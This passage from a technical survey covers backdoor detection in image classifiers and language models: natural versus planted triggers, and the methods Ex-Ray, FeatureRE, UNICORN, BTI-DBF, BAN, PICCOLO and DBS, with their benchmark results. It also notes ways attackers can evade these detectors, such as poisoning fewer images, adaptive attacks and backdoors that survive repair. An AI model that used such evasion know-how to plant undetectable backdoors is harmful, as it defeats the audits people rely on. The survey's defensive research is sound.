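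All of these tests can show that a trigger is unusual, or that it works on many pictures, but not that somebody planted it. In *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) apply a similar p-value to a different quantity, the largest lead that any input can give one label over all the others. They admit in a footnote that if the images of a class share a very uniform feature, the result is almost indistinguishable from a planted backdoor, and that ruling out such cases in general is still an open problem.

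### Small triggers that nobody planted

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a clean, publicly available ImageNet model. A 25 × 25 pixel patch in the top left corner makes the model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird. When enlarged, the patch shows what look like a junco's eyes and beak. It is a natural trigger, made of the features the model uses to recognise juncos.

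A clean model is more likely to have small natural triggers when some of its classes look alike. One clean model from round 2 of TrojAI has two classes of artificial traffic sign that are both blue octagons and differ only in a small symbol at the centre. A trigger only has to imitate that symbol to turn one class into the other. Neural Cleanse and ABS, the detector that looks for suspicious neurons, both reported this model as infected. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the round have natural triggers that are hard to tell from planted ones.

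A stricter size limit doesn't solve this, because it reduces false alarms but misses the larger backdoors. The planted patches in that round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) describe the difficulty more generally. A universal adversarial patch is a single patch that makes an unmodified model misclassify most inputs. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest such patch for each label, because nothing in its formula refers to poisoned training or to an attacker. Clean models have these patches too, so finding one does not show that a model has a backdoor. To infer a backdoor, one must also assume that the patches in clean models are large relative to the image and that planted triggers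 are small. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that the papers on these detectors never state this assumption or explain the connection.

The Neural Cleanse paper states that uninfected labels should need much larger changes than infected ones. But its picture of classes laid out along a line leaves out the shortcuts that real classifiers often have, where a small change is enough to reach a label without any backdoor. Planted triggers can be much smaller than these natural ones, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a backdoor in an ImageNet model that responds to a single pixel. Attackers can also choose larger triggers, however, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov produced another backdoored model that Neural Cleanse could not tell from a clean one.

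### Natural triggers in the TrojAI models

The final TrojAI report, by Reese and colleagues, describes a direct test of the belief about clean models. A team optimised patches against the clean and infected traffic-sign models of round 11, placing some on the sign and others in the background, in three sizes each. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5–15% of its area, similar to the planted triggers.

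Large patches worked well on nearly all models, infected or not. Small background patches (16 × 16 pixels in a 256 × 256 picture) typically succeeded less than 20% of the time, although a few models were much more vulnerable. Small patches on the sign did better. Their success rates were spread similarly over clean and infected models, except that some infected models had patches that worked more than 80% of the time. In many of these cases, the search had found the backdoor. When the patch targeted a class with a planted trigger, it led to that trigger's target label 73% of the time. Without the patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, the difference between clean and infected models largely disappeared. No small patch on a sign then appears to have exceeded 80%, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

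So the belief seems to hold in a weaker form than Neural Cleanse needs. Clean models do have small patches that change many predictions, but these are less reliable than planted triggers. This supports requiring a very high success rate, as Neural Cleanse does with its 99%. However, the result comes from one family of models, which their developers had trained, to varying degrees, to resist altered pictures. The patches also had to survive simulated effects such as rain and fog. A detector that edits pixels directly has an easier task, so it may find stronger natural triggers.

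A second analysis used each team's best entry in a round to count the clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged. In most of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4–14% of the clean models. In round 2, which Liu and colleagues describe as full of natural triggers, there were only 2 out of 72. The teams had probably found ways to dismiss most of these triggers by the time they submitted their best entries.

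It is unclear why these models look infected. The misjudged ones tended to have had more adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately altered pictures to resist them. In round 4 this was the only setting that distinguished them significantly from the other clean models. But according to Liu and colleagues, the organisers had introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers, and ABS did raise fewer false alarms in that round than in round 2. Both findings could hold if adversarial training removes the easiest natural triggers and also disturbs the cues that detectors rely on, but nobody has tested this. In round 5, which used text classifiers, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of eleven possible datasets. Reese and colleagues warn that these patterns did not appear in every round, and that the analysis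 doesn't establish that the misjudged models contain natural triggers.

A natural trigger can also be something other than a patch, such as a background that a model associates with a class. A model may associate cows with grass, or schools with football pitches, and an adversary might exploit the latter by building a pitch on a military base. To look for such shortcuts, the TrojAI researchers trained a classifier on satellite images and compared its error rate across conditions such as cloud cover and time of day. For military facilities, the error rate differed sharply between images taken from 8 to 9 o'clock and all others, with a z-score of −14.3, far beyond what sampling error would produce. The researchers tried many time windows and kept the most extreme, which exaggerates the score somewhat. They did not test whether detectors mistake such shortcuts for backdoors.

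### Comparing the trigger with the difference between classes

Ex-Ray, which Liu and colleagues propose, is an add-on to an existing detector. Suppose the detector has found a trigger that makes the network classify images of class V, the victim, as class T. If the trigger is natural, it should consist of the same features that already distinguish V from T. Ex-Ray compares the two sets of features in feature space, inside one of the network's later layers, because the same object can appear at different places in different pictures and a pixel comparison would miss it.

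Split the network at the chosen layer, so that g(x) holds the values there for a picture x, and h turns them into a label. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons M that satisfies two conditions for pictures x<sub>v</sub> from V and x<sub>t</sub> from T:

h((1 − M)·g(x<sub>v</sub>) + M·g(x<sub>t</sub>)) = T

h(M·g(x<sub>v</sub>) + (1 − M)·g(x<sub>t</sub>)) = V

M has a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron. In the first condition, copying the selected values from T into a picture of V turns it into T. In the second, copying the selected values from V into a picture of T turns it into V. Both directions matter because a trigger can hide the features of V as well as add those of T, and a one-way comparison may miss the hidden features.

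Ex-Ray computes M twice, first between clean pictures of V and T (M<sub>1</sub>), then between clean pictures of V and the same pictures with the trigger (M<sub>2</sub>). It dismisses the trigger as natural if the overlap is large:

Σ min(M<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub>) > β · min(Σ M<sub>1</sub>, Σ M<sub>2</sub>)

If M<sub>1</sub> selects ten neurons, M<sub>2</sub> selects six, and five are in both sets, the overlap is 5/6 of the smaller set. With one shared neuron, it is 1/6. Because the search for M is partly random, two masks can differ and still have the same effect. Ex-Ray therefore also swaps them, and dismisses the trigger if each mask, used in place of the other, changes the labels at least 80% of the time. A model counts as clean if Ex-Ray dismisses all its triggers.

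The table shows the effect on models with patch triggers, before and after adding Ex-Ray.

| Detector and TrojAI round | Infected models found | Clean models wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS, round 2 | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 0.71 → 0.88 |
| ABS, round 3 | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 0.70 → 0.87 |
| ABS, round 4 | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 0.44 → 0.86 |
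| Neural Cleanse, round 2 | 180 → 127 | 332 → 73 of 552 | 0.48 → 0.73 |

Ex-Ray removes most of the false alarms, but also 15–30% of the correct detections. The gain in accuracy is hard to interpret because there were at least twice as many clean models as infected ones. Calling every model in round 2 clean would be right about two thirds of the time. Neural Cleanse with Ex-Ray is only modestly more accurate than that, and without Ex-Ray it is much less accurate. Liu and colleagues had also chosen generous size limits for ABS, so that it would miss few backdoors and leave Ex-Ray plenty of triggers to sort. On the competition's hidden test models, Ex-Ray raised the AUC of ABS from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4, which put the combination first in both rounds.

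The filter also makes it feasible to search for larger triggers. In a test with backdoors that respond to a mixture of features from two ordinary classes, ABS needed such a high size limit that it flagged all 20 clean models. Ex-Ray cut these false alarms to four and kept all five correct detections.

Two failures show the limits of Ex-Ray's approach. In one clean model, two classes looked so alike that an almost arbitrary smudge could turn one into the other. The smudge had little in common with either class, so Ex-Ray mistook it for a planted trigger. In an infected model, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the victim and target classes differed in whether their borders were red or white. Ex-Ray took the polygon for part of that difference and judged the model clean. An adaptive attacker could also increase Ex-Ray's false alarms, but only with a noticeable loss in the model's accuracy.

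A natural trigger can still do harm, since anyone who finds the junco patch can use it. Liu and colleagues argue that it still matters whether a trigger was planted, because a planted backdoor is a reason to reject a model, while a natural trigger calls for caution or better training data. Planted and natural triggers also respond differently to repair. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 models, half of them clean, the same amount of unlearning raised the average size of the smallest trigger from 19 to 97 in the infected models but only from about 26 to 60 in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy.

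### Checking whether repair removes the trigger

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, use a similar difference to detect backdoors. They found that Neural Cleanse often returns a universal adversarial pattern. For one CIFAR-10 model, its supposed trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane. Their method, calibrated trigger inversion, makes a repaired copy of the suspect model, then searches for a trigger that works on the original but fails on the copy. Because the two models are nearly the same, an ordinary adversarial pattern should fool both, while a planted trigger should fool only the original if the repair worked.

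For the repair, they retrain the model on a small set of trusted images, with one penalty that keeps its weights close to the original and another that pushes its internal representation of the images away from the old one. The search for label c then adjusts the trigger T to minimise

ℓ(c, f(x + T)) + ℓ(y, f*(x + T))

where f is the original model, f* is the repaired copy and y is the correct label of x. The first term is small if the trigger fools the original, and the second if the copy still recognises the picture. There is no penalty on size, so a large but faint trigger has no disadvantage.

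The score for each label is meant to measure how much better the trigger works before the repair than after it. If a trigger sends 98% of pictures to c in the original model and 5% in the repaired copy, the difference is 0.93. For a natural pattern with 95% and 90%, it is 0.05. The printed algorithm instead subtracts the copy's share of correct answers, which is probably a misprint, since it would give a perfect backdoor a score of zero. The model's score is the highest score over all labels. The method doesn't depend on comparing labels, so it should in principle also suit models with only two labels or with many infected labels, but Lukas and Kerschbaum tested neither.

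On CIFAR-10, the AUC was between 0.65 and 0.76 for six kinds of backdoor. On ImageNet, it was at least 0.95 for four of them, but 0.63 for a backdoor that responds to image warping and 0.55 for one with an adversarially designed trigger. In tests with small patches, the calibrated search beat Neural Cleanse for every number of poisoned images tried. Those tests used only three models per setting on ImageNet, so the high figures there are rough.

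Detection also became easier as the attack grew stronger. With five poisoned images, a CIFAR-10 backdoor worked 69% of the time and the detection AUC was 0.56, little better than chance. With twenty, attack success rose to 99% and the AUC to 0.80. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor much harder to detect by poisoning fewer images, though it will work less often.

The method depends on the repair removing the backdoor. If the copy still contains it, the planted trigger fools both models, and the method mistakes it for a natural one. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that an attacker who controls the whole training process could produce backdoors that survived the repair and were hard to detect, with a detection AUC of at most 0.66.

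## Searching for triggers that are not small fixed patches

Most of the searches described so far, including Lukas and Kerschbaum's, look for one fixed pixel change that works on every picture, so they often miss triggers such as image warping. Since 2022, several groups have tried to find such triggers by describing their effects in feature space, where a warp or a colour filter may be as simple as a sticker is in pixel space.

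### Triggers that the formula represents badly

Neural Cleanse assumes that a trigger is small and fixed, works on inputs from all classes, and is defined in pixel space. It also assumes that only a minority of labels are infected. Many attacks break one or more of these assumptions.

| Trigger | What it does to a picture | Assumptions it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Faint overlay | Blends it with another image or a wave pattern | 1 |
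| Warping | Shifts parts of it slightly | 1 and 4 |
| Style change | Applies a photographic filter or another visual style | 1 and 4 |
| Reduced colour depth | Rounds its colours to fewer levels | 1 and 4 |
| Input-specific pattern | Adds a pattern drawn for that picture alone | 2 |
| Object in the scene | Shows a certain object, such as sunglasses | 2 and 4 |

The faint overlay is the mildest case because the formula can express a blend exactly. If the attacker mixes 10% of a cartoon into every 32 × 32 picture, the mask is 0.1 at all 1,024 pixels, so its size is 102, compared with 16 for a 4 × 4 sticker. But a smaller pattern can work too. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested Neural Cleanse in *BAN*, and it flagged 59 of 60 models with a blended trigger.

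Warping is harder for the formula to imitate. When a warp moves an edge by one pixel, the same spot may turn from dark to light in one picture and from light to dark in another, so no fixed colour suits both. Rounding colours causes a similar problem. With 32 brightness levels instead of 256, 130 rises to 132, while 133 falls to 132. Some photographic filters are close to an even tint, which the formula can imitate with a large, weak mask. It can't imitate a filter that raises contrast, because blending only brings colours closer together.

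*UNICORN* tested the triggers that Neural Cleanse found in models with different kinds of backdoor. Their success rate on unseen pictures was 90–92% for patches and overlays, 64–74% for three Instagram filters, 62% for warping and 56% for reduced colour depth.

An input-specific trigger can be small and made of ordinary pixels, but a generator draws a new one for each picture. Abbasi and colleagues describe these triggers as non-reusable, since a pattern drawn for one picture doesn't work on another. In tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 60 models with this kind of backdoor.

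When a trigger is an object in the scene, its position, size and lighting vary between images. According to Abbasi and colleagues, sunglasses, T-shirts and similar objects work well as triggers under many conditions, but they are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. A fixed patch might still be a fair approximation of such a trigger in a dataset of aligned faces, where glasses always appear in about the same place.

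### Backdoors without a trigger

Some attacks use no trigger at all. In a sample-targeted attack, the attacker picks one or a few pictures and makes the model misclassify only those, for example one photograph of a car as a cat. Researchers call these models backdoored too, though this stretches the meaning of the word. The attack breaks the third assumption completely, because the hidden behaviour needn't extend even to other pictures of cars.

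*CLEAR* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2021), by the group behind GangSweep, tests Neural Cleanse and GangSweep on sample-targeted attacks. Both methods reconstruct the trigger when it is a white square, but on a sample-targeted model they return patterns that resemble universal adversarial perturbations, much like those from clean models. This is to be expected, because both methods look for an easy way to move many pictures to a label, and one misclassified photograph doesn't make that any easier. Neither detected a single infected model in tests with several sample-targeted attacks on three image datasets.

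CLEAR searches in feature space. A car photograph that the model classifies as a cat still lies among other cars there, so the model's decision boundary has to bend around it, forming a small pocket. To find such a pocket, CLEAR starts with the feature values of five clean pictures from one class. It tries to adjust them so that the model still assigns all five to that class but assigns their average to another, while a penalty keeps the five close together. It flags the model if more than half of these searches succeed.

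CLEAR detected 87–100% of the infected models on CIFAR-10 and a set of car photographs, and 60–95% on ten ImageNet classes. The paper gives no results for clean models, so it doesn't show how often such pockets occur without an attack.

### Looking for the backdoor inside the network

ABS, published in 2019 like Neural Cleanse, also starts with the network's internal neurons. It feeds clean pictures to the model, sets one neuron at a time to different values, and measures how the label scores change. A neuron is suspicious if certain values sharply raise one label's score whatever the picture shows. ABS then searches for a trigger that activates this neuron, and flags the model if adding the trigger to pictures makes the model predict that label often enough.

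FeatureRE, a detector by Wang, Mei and colleagues, looks for a group of neurons instead. It relies on the fact that a successful backdoor overrides everything else in the picture. Suppose a layer has only three neurons, and the trigger always sets the third to 5 while the rest of the picture determines the first two. The layer's values for every picture with the trigger then lie on the plane where the third value is 5.

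Wang, Mei and colleagues examined how triggers affect neurons in CIFAR-10 classifiers with six kinds of backdoor, including patches and warping. In the last convolutional layer, they picked the 3% of neurons most important to the backdoor and plotted their combined value against the two main directions in which clean pictures vary. Most pictures with the trigger had similar values on the chosen neurons and formed a flat sheet, while the clean pictures did not. They call this sheet a hyperplane, but if the trigger fixes the values of several neurons, the sheet strictly has too few dimensions to be one.

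To search for the hyperplane, FeatureRE splits the network as Ex-Ray does, with g(x) for the values in the chosen layer and h for the part that turns them into a label. For a candidate label y<sub>t</sub>, it minimises

ℓ(y<sub>t</sub>, h((1 − m)·g(x) + m·t))

This is the Neural Cleanse formula applied at a later layer. The mask m selects neurons instead of pixels, and t holds the values they should take.

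The move creates a new problem, because a search that can set internal values freely may find values that no realistic picture would produce. FeatureRE therefore trains a second network, F, which turns a clean picture into one with a possible trigger. It doesn't choose t freely but takes the average of g(F(x)) over the clean samples. The search also has to respect three limits:

- F(x) must stay close to the original picture, with a mean squared difference of at most 0.15 after preprocessing.
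- The selected neurons must take similar values for all pictures that F produces, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25.
- The mask may cover at most 5% of the layer.

For every pair of source and target labels, the program alternates between improving F and improving m. It flags the model if inserting the values t into the layer makes the model classify more than 80% of the pictures as the target label.

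The table shows detection accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 20 infected and 20 clean models for each kind of trigger. A detector that called every model clean would score 50%.

| Trigger | FeatureRE | ABS | DeepInspect | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Photographic filter | 93% | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| Warping | 93% | 78% | 73% | 73% |
| Input-specific | 95% | 58% | 55% | 55% |

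Including two further tests of warping, on handwritten digits and traffic signs, FeatureRE's average accuracy was 93%. It used only ten clean pictures per class, though accuracy dropped considerably with fewer. It also classified 18 of 20 models correctly in a test where the backdoor made models label each class as the next one, so every label was infected. An adaptive attacker reduced FeatureRE's accuracy to 65%, but the backdoored models also became about seven percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures.

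### UNICORN: learning a space where the trigger is simple

The same group's next detector, UNICORN, returns to the mask and pattern but first converts the picture into another form:

x′ = φ<sup>−1</sup>((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·Δ)

Here φ is a transformation of the picture and φ<sup>−1</sup> reverses it. If φ does nothing, this is the original Neural Cleanse formula. A well-chosen φ can make a large trigger compact. For example, faint stripes change every pixel of a picture, but if φ describes the picture as a sum of waves, a mask that covers one or two numbers is enough to add the stripes.

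The defender doesn't know which φ suits the attacker's trigger, so UNICORN trains two neural networks, P and Q, to approximate φ and its inverse, and optimises them together with the mask and pattern. Converting a picture with P and then back with Q must leave it almost unchanged. The mask may cover at most 10% of the converted picture, and the picture with the trigger must score at least 0.85 for structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical.

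These limits don't ensure that the search finds a backdoor, because many general transformations can also mislead a model. UNICORN therefore requires the trigger to override the rest of the picture inside the network. It looks for a second mask, m′, over the values in a late layer, and minimises

ℓ(y<sub>t</sub>, h(m′·g(x′) + (1 − m′)·g(x″))) + |m′|

where x′ is a picture with the trigger and x″ is a different clean picture. The loss is small if the selected values from x′ are enough to produce the target label when all the others come from x″. By default, m′ covers at most 10% of the layer.

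This requirement and the learned transformation both matter. Without the requirement, the average success rate of the inverted triggers on one architecture fell from 94% to 65%. Adding the requirement to Neural Cleanse without the transformation raised detection accuracy for a photographic filter only from 52.5% to 55%.

*UNICORN* reports an average attack success rate of 95.60% for its inverted triggers, across eight kinds of backdoor and nine network architectures. This is the share of unseen pictures that the triggers send to the target label, not a detection rate. Every model in the test was infected, so the result does not measure false alarms. A search that found equally successful triggers in clean models would be useless for detection.

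The average also doesn't show that UNICORN would probably have missed some backdoors. It flags a model if the trigger it inverts for any label works on more than 90% of pictures, but in five of the 88 combinations of backdoor, dataset and architecture, the inverted trigger worked on only 82–88%.

A separate experiment tested detection on CIFAR-10, with 20 infected models for each of three kinds of trigger and 20 clean ones. UNICORN and Neural Cleanse were both 95% accurate for patches. For a photographic filter, UNICORN was 97.5% accurate and Neural Cleanse 52.5%, and for warping they were 92.5% and 67.5% accurate. UNICORN wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean models. It took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse because it still searches every label and has more to optimise.

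None of the eight backdoors used to test UNICORN had an input-specific trigger. Such a trigger would have been a harder test because UNICORN keeps a fixed mask and pattern.

### BTI-DBF: identifying the ordinary features first

FeatureRE and UNICORN both have to guess what the backdoor looks like inside the network. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, start from the features that the model uses for ordinary pictures, because the defender has examples of those. Their method, BTI-DBF, first finds a mask m over the values in a late layer that minimises

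ℓ(y, h(m·g(x))) − ℓ(y, h((1 − m)·g(x)))

where y is the correct label of the clean picture x. The first term is small if the selected features are enough to classify the picture correctly. The second rewards a mask whose leftover features lead to wrong answers. If the model is infected, those leftovers should include the backdoor.

In the second step, a generator G learns to alter pictures by minimising

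‖(g(x) − g(G(x)))·m‖ − ‖(g(x) − g(G(x)))·(1 − m)‖

subject to a limit on how far G(x) may differ from x. The generator therefore tries to leave the ordinary features alone and change the others as much as possible. Neither formula contains a target label, so one search is enough. The defender feeds the altered pictures to the model and takes the label it outputs most often as the attacker's target. The search took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, while UNICORN needed more than 20 times as long.

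Xu, Huang and colleagues trained ten infected CIFAR-10 models for each kind of backdoor and ran every method five times on each model. The table shows how often each method identified the right target label. Random guessing would identify it 10% of the time.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint overlay | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
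| Warping | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Input-specific | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| Reduced colour depth | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

FeatureRE's low numbers are surprising given its accuracy of 93% and 95% on warping and input-specific triggers. The two papers measured different things, which may explain part of the gap. FeatureRE classifies a model by inserting values into the network, whereas this comparison used the pictures each method generated. A picture from F can have roughly the right values on the selected neurons and still fail to activate the backdoor. Like UNICORN's 95.60%, these results come only from infected models, so they don't measure false alarms.

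Most of BTI-DBF's success came from its first step, which produces the mask. Without the mask, the generator found the right label in only 22–68% of runs, depending on the backdoor.

### BAN: disturbing the weights

Xu, Liu and colleagues found a weakness in that first step. A mask of all ones can score well without separating anything. It keeps all the ordinary features, so the first term is small. The leftover features are then all zero, so the model can do little better than guess, and the second term also looks good. With ten labels, an even guess has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. For a patch backdoor, this step found a mask with a size of 8,054 out of a possible 8,192, and the loss on the leftover features was 2.17.

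They address this by adding a penalty, λ·|m|, to the formula. The mask for the patch backdoor then shrank to 2,259, and the loss on the leftover features dropped to 0.26. The model could therefore still classify most pictures correctly from the leftover features, which suggests that a simple patch leaves only a weak trace in this layer. In their tests, the original BTI-DBF flagged 5 of 20 models with patches and none of the 20 with faint overlays. With the penalty, it flagged 18 of the models with patches and all 20 with overlays.

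Xu, Liu and colleagues conclude that feature-space detectors rely too heavily on backdoors that stand out clearly from ordinary features. Their evidence for patches is good, but the contrast with other triggers is less certain. They take the leftover features' losses of 2.34 for warping triggers and 2.25 for input-specific triggers as a sign of prominent backdoor features, but guessing would give a similar loss of 2.30, and the masks still covered more than 90% of the layer. Only the loss for reduced colour depth, 2.80, is clearly above the guessing level.

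Their own detector, BAN, adds information from the network's weights:

1. It multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by numbers close to 1, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean pictures. In a clean model, the errors spread over many labels. In an infected model, they tend to collect on the target label, because the backdoor offers a shortcut to it.
2. It finds the mask of ordinary features, using the formula with the size penalty.
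3. It runs clean pictures through the disturbed network, keeps only the leftover features, and checks whether the predictions concentrate on one label.

The second step is there because the first gives quite different results from run to run. BAN reports whether the model is infected and which label is the likely target, but it never produces a trigger, so it is no longer trigger inversion in the original sense.

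The table shows how many models each method flagged on CIFAR-10. Each row covers 60 models, 20 for each of three architectures. The results for BTI-DBF are from its improved version.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF, improved | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Faint overlay | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Warping | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
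| Input-specific | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| Reduced colour depth | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

BAN classified 97.2% of all these models correctly, the improved BTI-DBF 86.4%, UNICORN 78.6%, FeatureRE 72.5% and Neural Cleanse 60.6%. These averages include five infected models for every clean one, so false alarms have little effect on them. UNICORN flagged a third of the clean models. On the architecture and dataset that UNICORN's own detection test also used, it flagged 6 of 20 clean models, compared with 1 in its own test. Neural Cleanse raised no false alarms and found more patches and overlays than FeatureRE, UNICORN or BTI-DBF.

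BAN is also faster than BTI-DBF, taking 56 seconds instead of 77 on CIFAR-10 and 19 minutes instead of 97 on 200 ImageNet classes. BAN's developers ran these comparisons, and other teams might get different results, as happened with FeatureRE and UNICORN.

### Repair with feature-space methods

These methods also include ways to remove a backdoor. FeatureRE reverses the sign of the selected neurons, BTI-DBF uses the pictures it generates to make the model unlearn the backdoor, and BAN trains the model to give correct answers despite the disturbed weights. The table gives the attack success rate that remained after removal in tests on CIFAR-10 by Xu, Liu and colleagues.

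| Trigger | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.8% | 13.1% | 2.0% |
| Faint overlay | 39.3% | 100% | 4.1% |
| Warping | 0.0% | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| Input-specific | 0.0% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Reduced colour depth | 98.1% | 2.7% | 2.6% |

Wang, Mei and colleagues reported an average of 0.26% for FeatureRE, but they tested repair only on filters, warping and input-specific triggers. It also worked on the last two in the later tests. The results for BTI-DBF on faint overlays conflict. Xu, Huang and colleagues reported 7.9%, but the table lists 100%. BAN's repair reduced accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, but by 5 to 7 percentage points on 200 ImageNet classes.

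Xu, Huang and colleagues also use BTI-DBF to clean incoming pictures. They train another network to undo what the generator does and pass every picture through it before classification. *REFINE* (2025) argues that cleaning inputs with inverted triggers has intrinsic limitations and proposes a defence that doesn't use inversion.

### Which assumptions only moved

The newer detectors no longer require a small, fixed patch, but they have put other limits in its place.

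| Method | Limit on the change to the picture | Assumption about the inside of the network |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureRE | Small on average | The trigger gives at most 5% of a layer nearly the same values in every picture |
| UNICORN | Visually similar, and at most 10% of the learned space | At most 10% of a layer is enough to decide the label |
| BTI-DBF | Small | Backdoor features are separate from ordinary ones |
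| BAN | None | The same separation, and small weight changes cause errors towards the target label |

FeatureRE and UNICORN mostly apply the first two assumptions to the trigger's effect inside the network instead of its appearance in the picture. The trigger can cover the whole picture, but that effect must be compact. The trigger can also look different in every picture, but for FeatureRE it must always produce nearly the same values on the selected neurons.

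The new size limits affect the results. *UNICORN* measured how closely the internal effect of its inverted trigger matched that of a planted patch, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The match was 0.88 with the usual 10% limit on the mask, 0.46 with a 1% limit, and 0.80 with a 20% limit. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to choose the best limit.

There are good reasons to expect a backdoor to have a compact and consistent effect. It has to work on many different pictures without disturbing ordinary classification, and it is hard to see how it could do so without some signal that the rest of the network responds to. When an adaptive attacker broke this pattern in FeatureRE's tests, accuracy fell. But the BTI-DBF paper acknowledges that its method also relies to some extent on backdoor features being separate from ordinary ones, and the BAN paper points out that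 a fixed mask doesn't always match the actual division between the two.

The detectors in this section largely drop the fourth assumption, that the trigger is in the pixels. FeatureRE and UNICORN also weaken the fifth, because they compare each trigger's success with a fixed threshold instead of comparing the labels with one another. This probably makes false alarms more likely. A network that can warp, tint and redraw a picture has many more ways to make a clean model misclassify it than a small patch does, and under a fixed threshold each one that succeeds counts as a backdoor.

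## Applying trigger search to language models

All the searches described so far change a picture, or the values inside a network, in many small steps, but text can't be changed this way. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of values that the rest of the network works with. In BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, each embedding has 768 values. No token lies halfway between "good" and "bad", so the lookup gives the optimiser no direction in which to improve a trigger.

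*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with a classifier from round 6 of TrojAI whose trigger is the word "immensity". Optimising the embedding directly, which avoids the lookup, produced an embedding that changed the label of all 20 test sentences but belonged to no real word. The closest word, "lankan", worked on only 25% of them. An earlier method, GBDA, instead searches for a mixture of tokens and then keeps those with the largest weights. The model splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity", but GBDA returned "im", "van" and "duty", which form no word and worked 70% of the time.

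The trigger's unknown length is another obstacle. Neural Cleanse can start with a large mask and shrink it gradually, but a phrase can only lose whole tokens. If the search allows a long phrase from the start, it easily finds one that changes the label even in a clean model.

Models that write text add a third problem. They have no short list of labels to try, because the attacker's target can be any sentence. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token target for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000<sup>7</sup> possibilities, or about 3 × 10<sup>31</sup>.

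### Searching for whole words

PICCOLO deals with the first two problems in text classifiers. It represents an unknown word as a list x of 7,000 probabilities, one for each word in a dictionary of common words, and replaces the lookup with two multiplications:

embedding = x · M<sub>1</sub> · M<sub>2</sub>

The table M<sub>1</sub> converts words to tokens, and M<sub>2</sub> converts tokens to embeddings. For a known word, x contains a single 1 and the model behaves as before. For an unknown word, x contains probabilities that the optimiser can adjust gradually. Raising the probability of "immensity" raises "im", "men" and "sity" together, so the search can't combine pieces of different words. On the round 6 test models, searching over separate tokens instead lowered PICCOLO's accuracy from 0.907 to 0.819.

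PICCOLO inserts two unknown words into clean sentences and runs the search for each label. It then tests the most likely words, alone and in pairs, and flags the model if any word or pair changes the label more than 90% of the time.

Long triggers can pass this test. One round 6 model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair from it worked reliably. Three of the words did work together, but the search ranked one of them only 330th. PICCOLO therefore also measures how strongly the model reacts to a single word, even if that word doesn't change the label:

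1. It adds the word to half of a set of sentences. It then trains a simple linear classifier to tell, from the network's internal summary of a sentence, whether the word is there. The classifier's weights θ show how the network encodes the word.
2. It varies each value in the summary and records how much this changes the target label's lead over the original label. The result is a list of importances, I.
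3. It computes Σ θ<sub>k</sub>·I<sub>k</sub> over all values k and flags the model if the sum is above 170.

The sum is large if the values that reveal the word also determine the label. It was 193 for "belief" in the model with the seven-word trigger, compared with 119 for the most likely word in a clean model. Without this test, accuracy in round 6 fell from 0.907 to 0.769. The threshold of 170 comes from experience with these models, so it may not suit others.

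Reese and colleagues report that PICCOLO reached an AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models, about half of them infected, and came first in rounds 6 and 7. Two of the attacks used on these models rewrite the sentence instead of adding a fixed phrase, one by giving it a particular structure and the other by replacing words with near-synonyms. Liu and colleagues explain that these rewrites still favour certain words, such as "when you" at the start of a clause, which PICCOLO can find.

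### From a mixture of tokens to a single one

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, return to mixtures of tokens. Their method, DBS, fills each position in the trigger with a weighted average of the embeddings of all tokens, 30,522 of them in BERT. The weight of token j is

α<sub>j</sub> = exp(w<sub>j</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(w<sub>k</sub>/τ)

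The search adjusts the numbers w, and the temperature τ controls how evenly the weights are spread. Suppose there are only three tokens, with w equal to 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 5, their weights are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. At a temperature of 1 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and at 0.2 the first token has a weight of 0.993.

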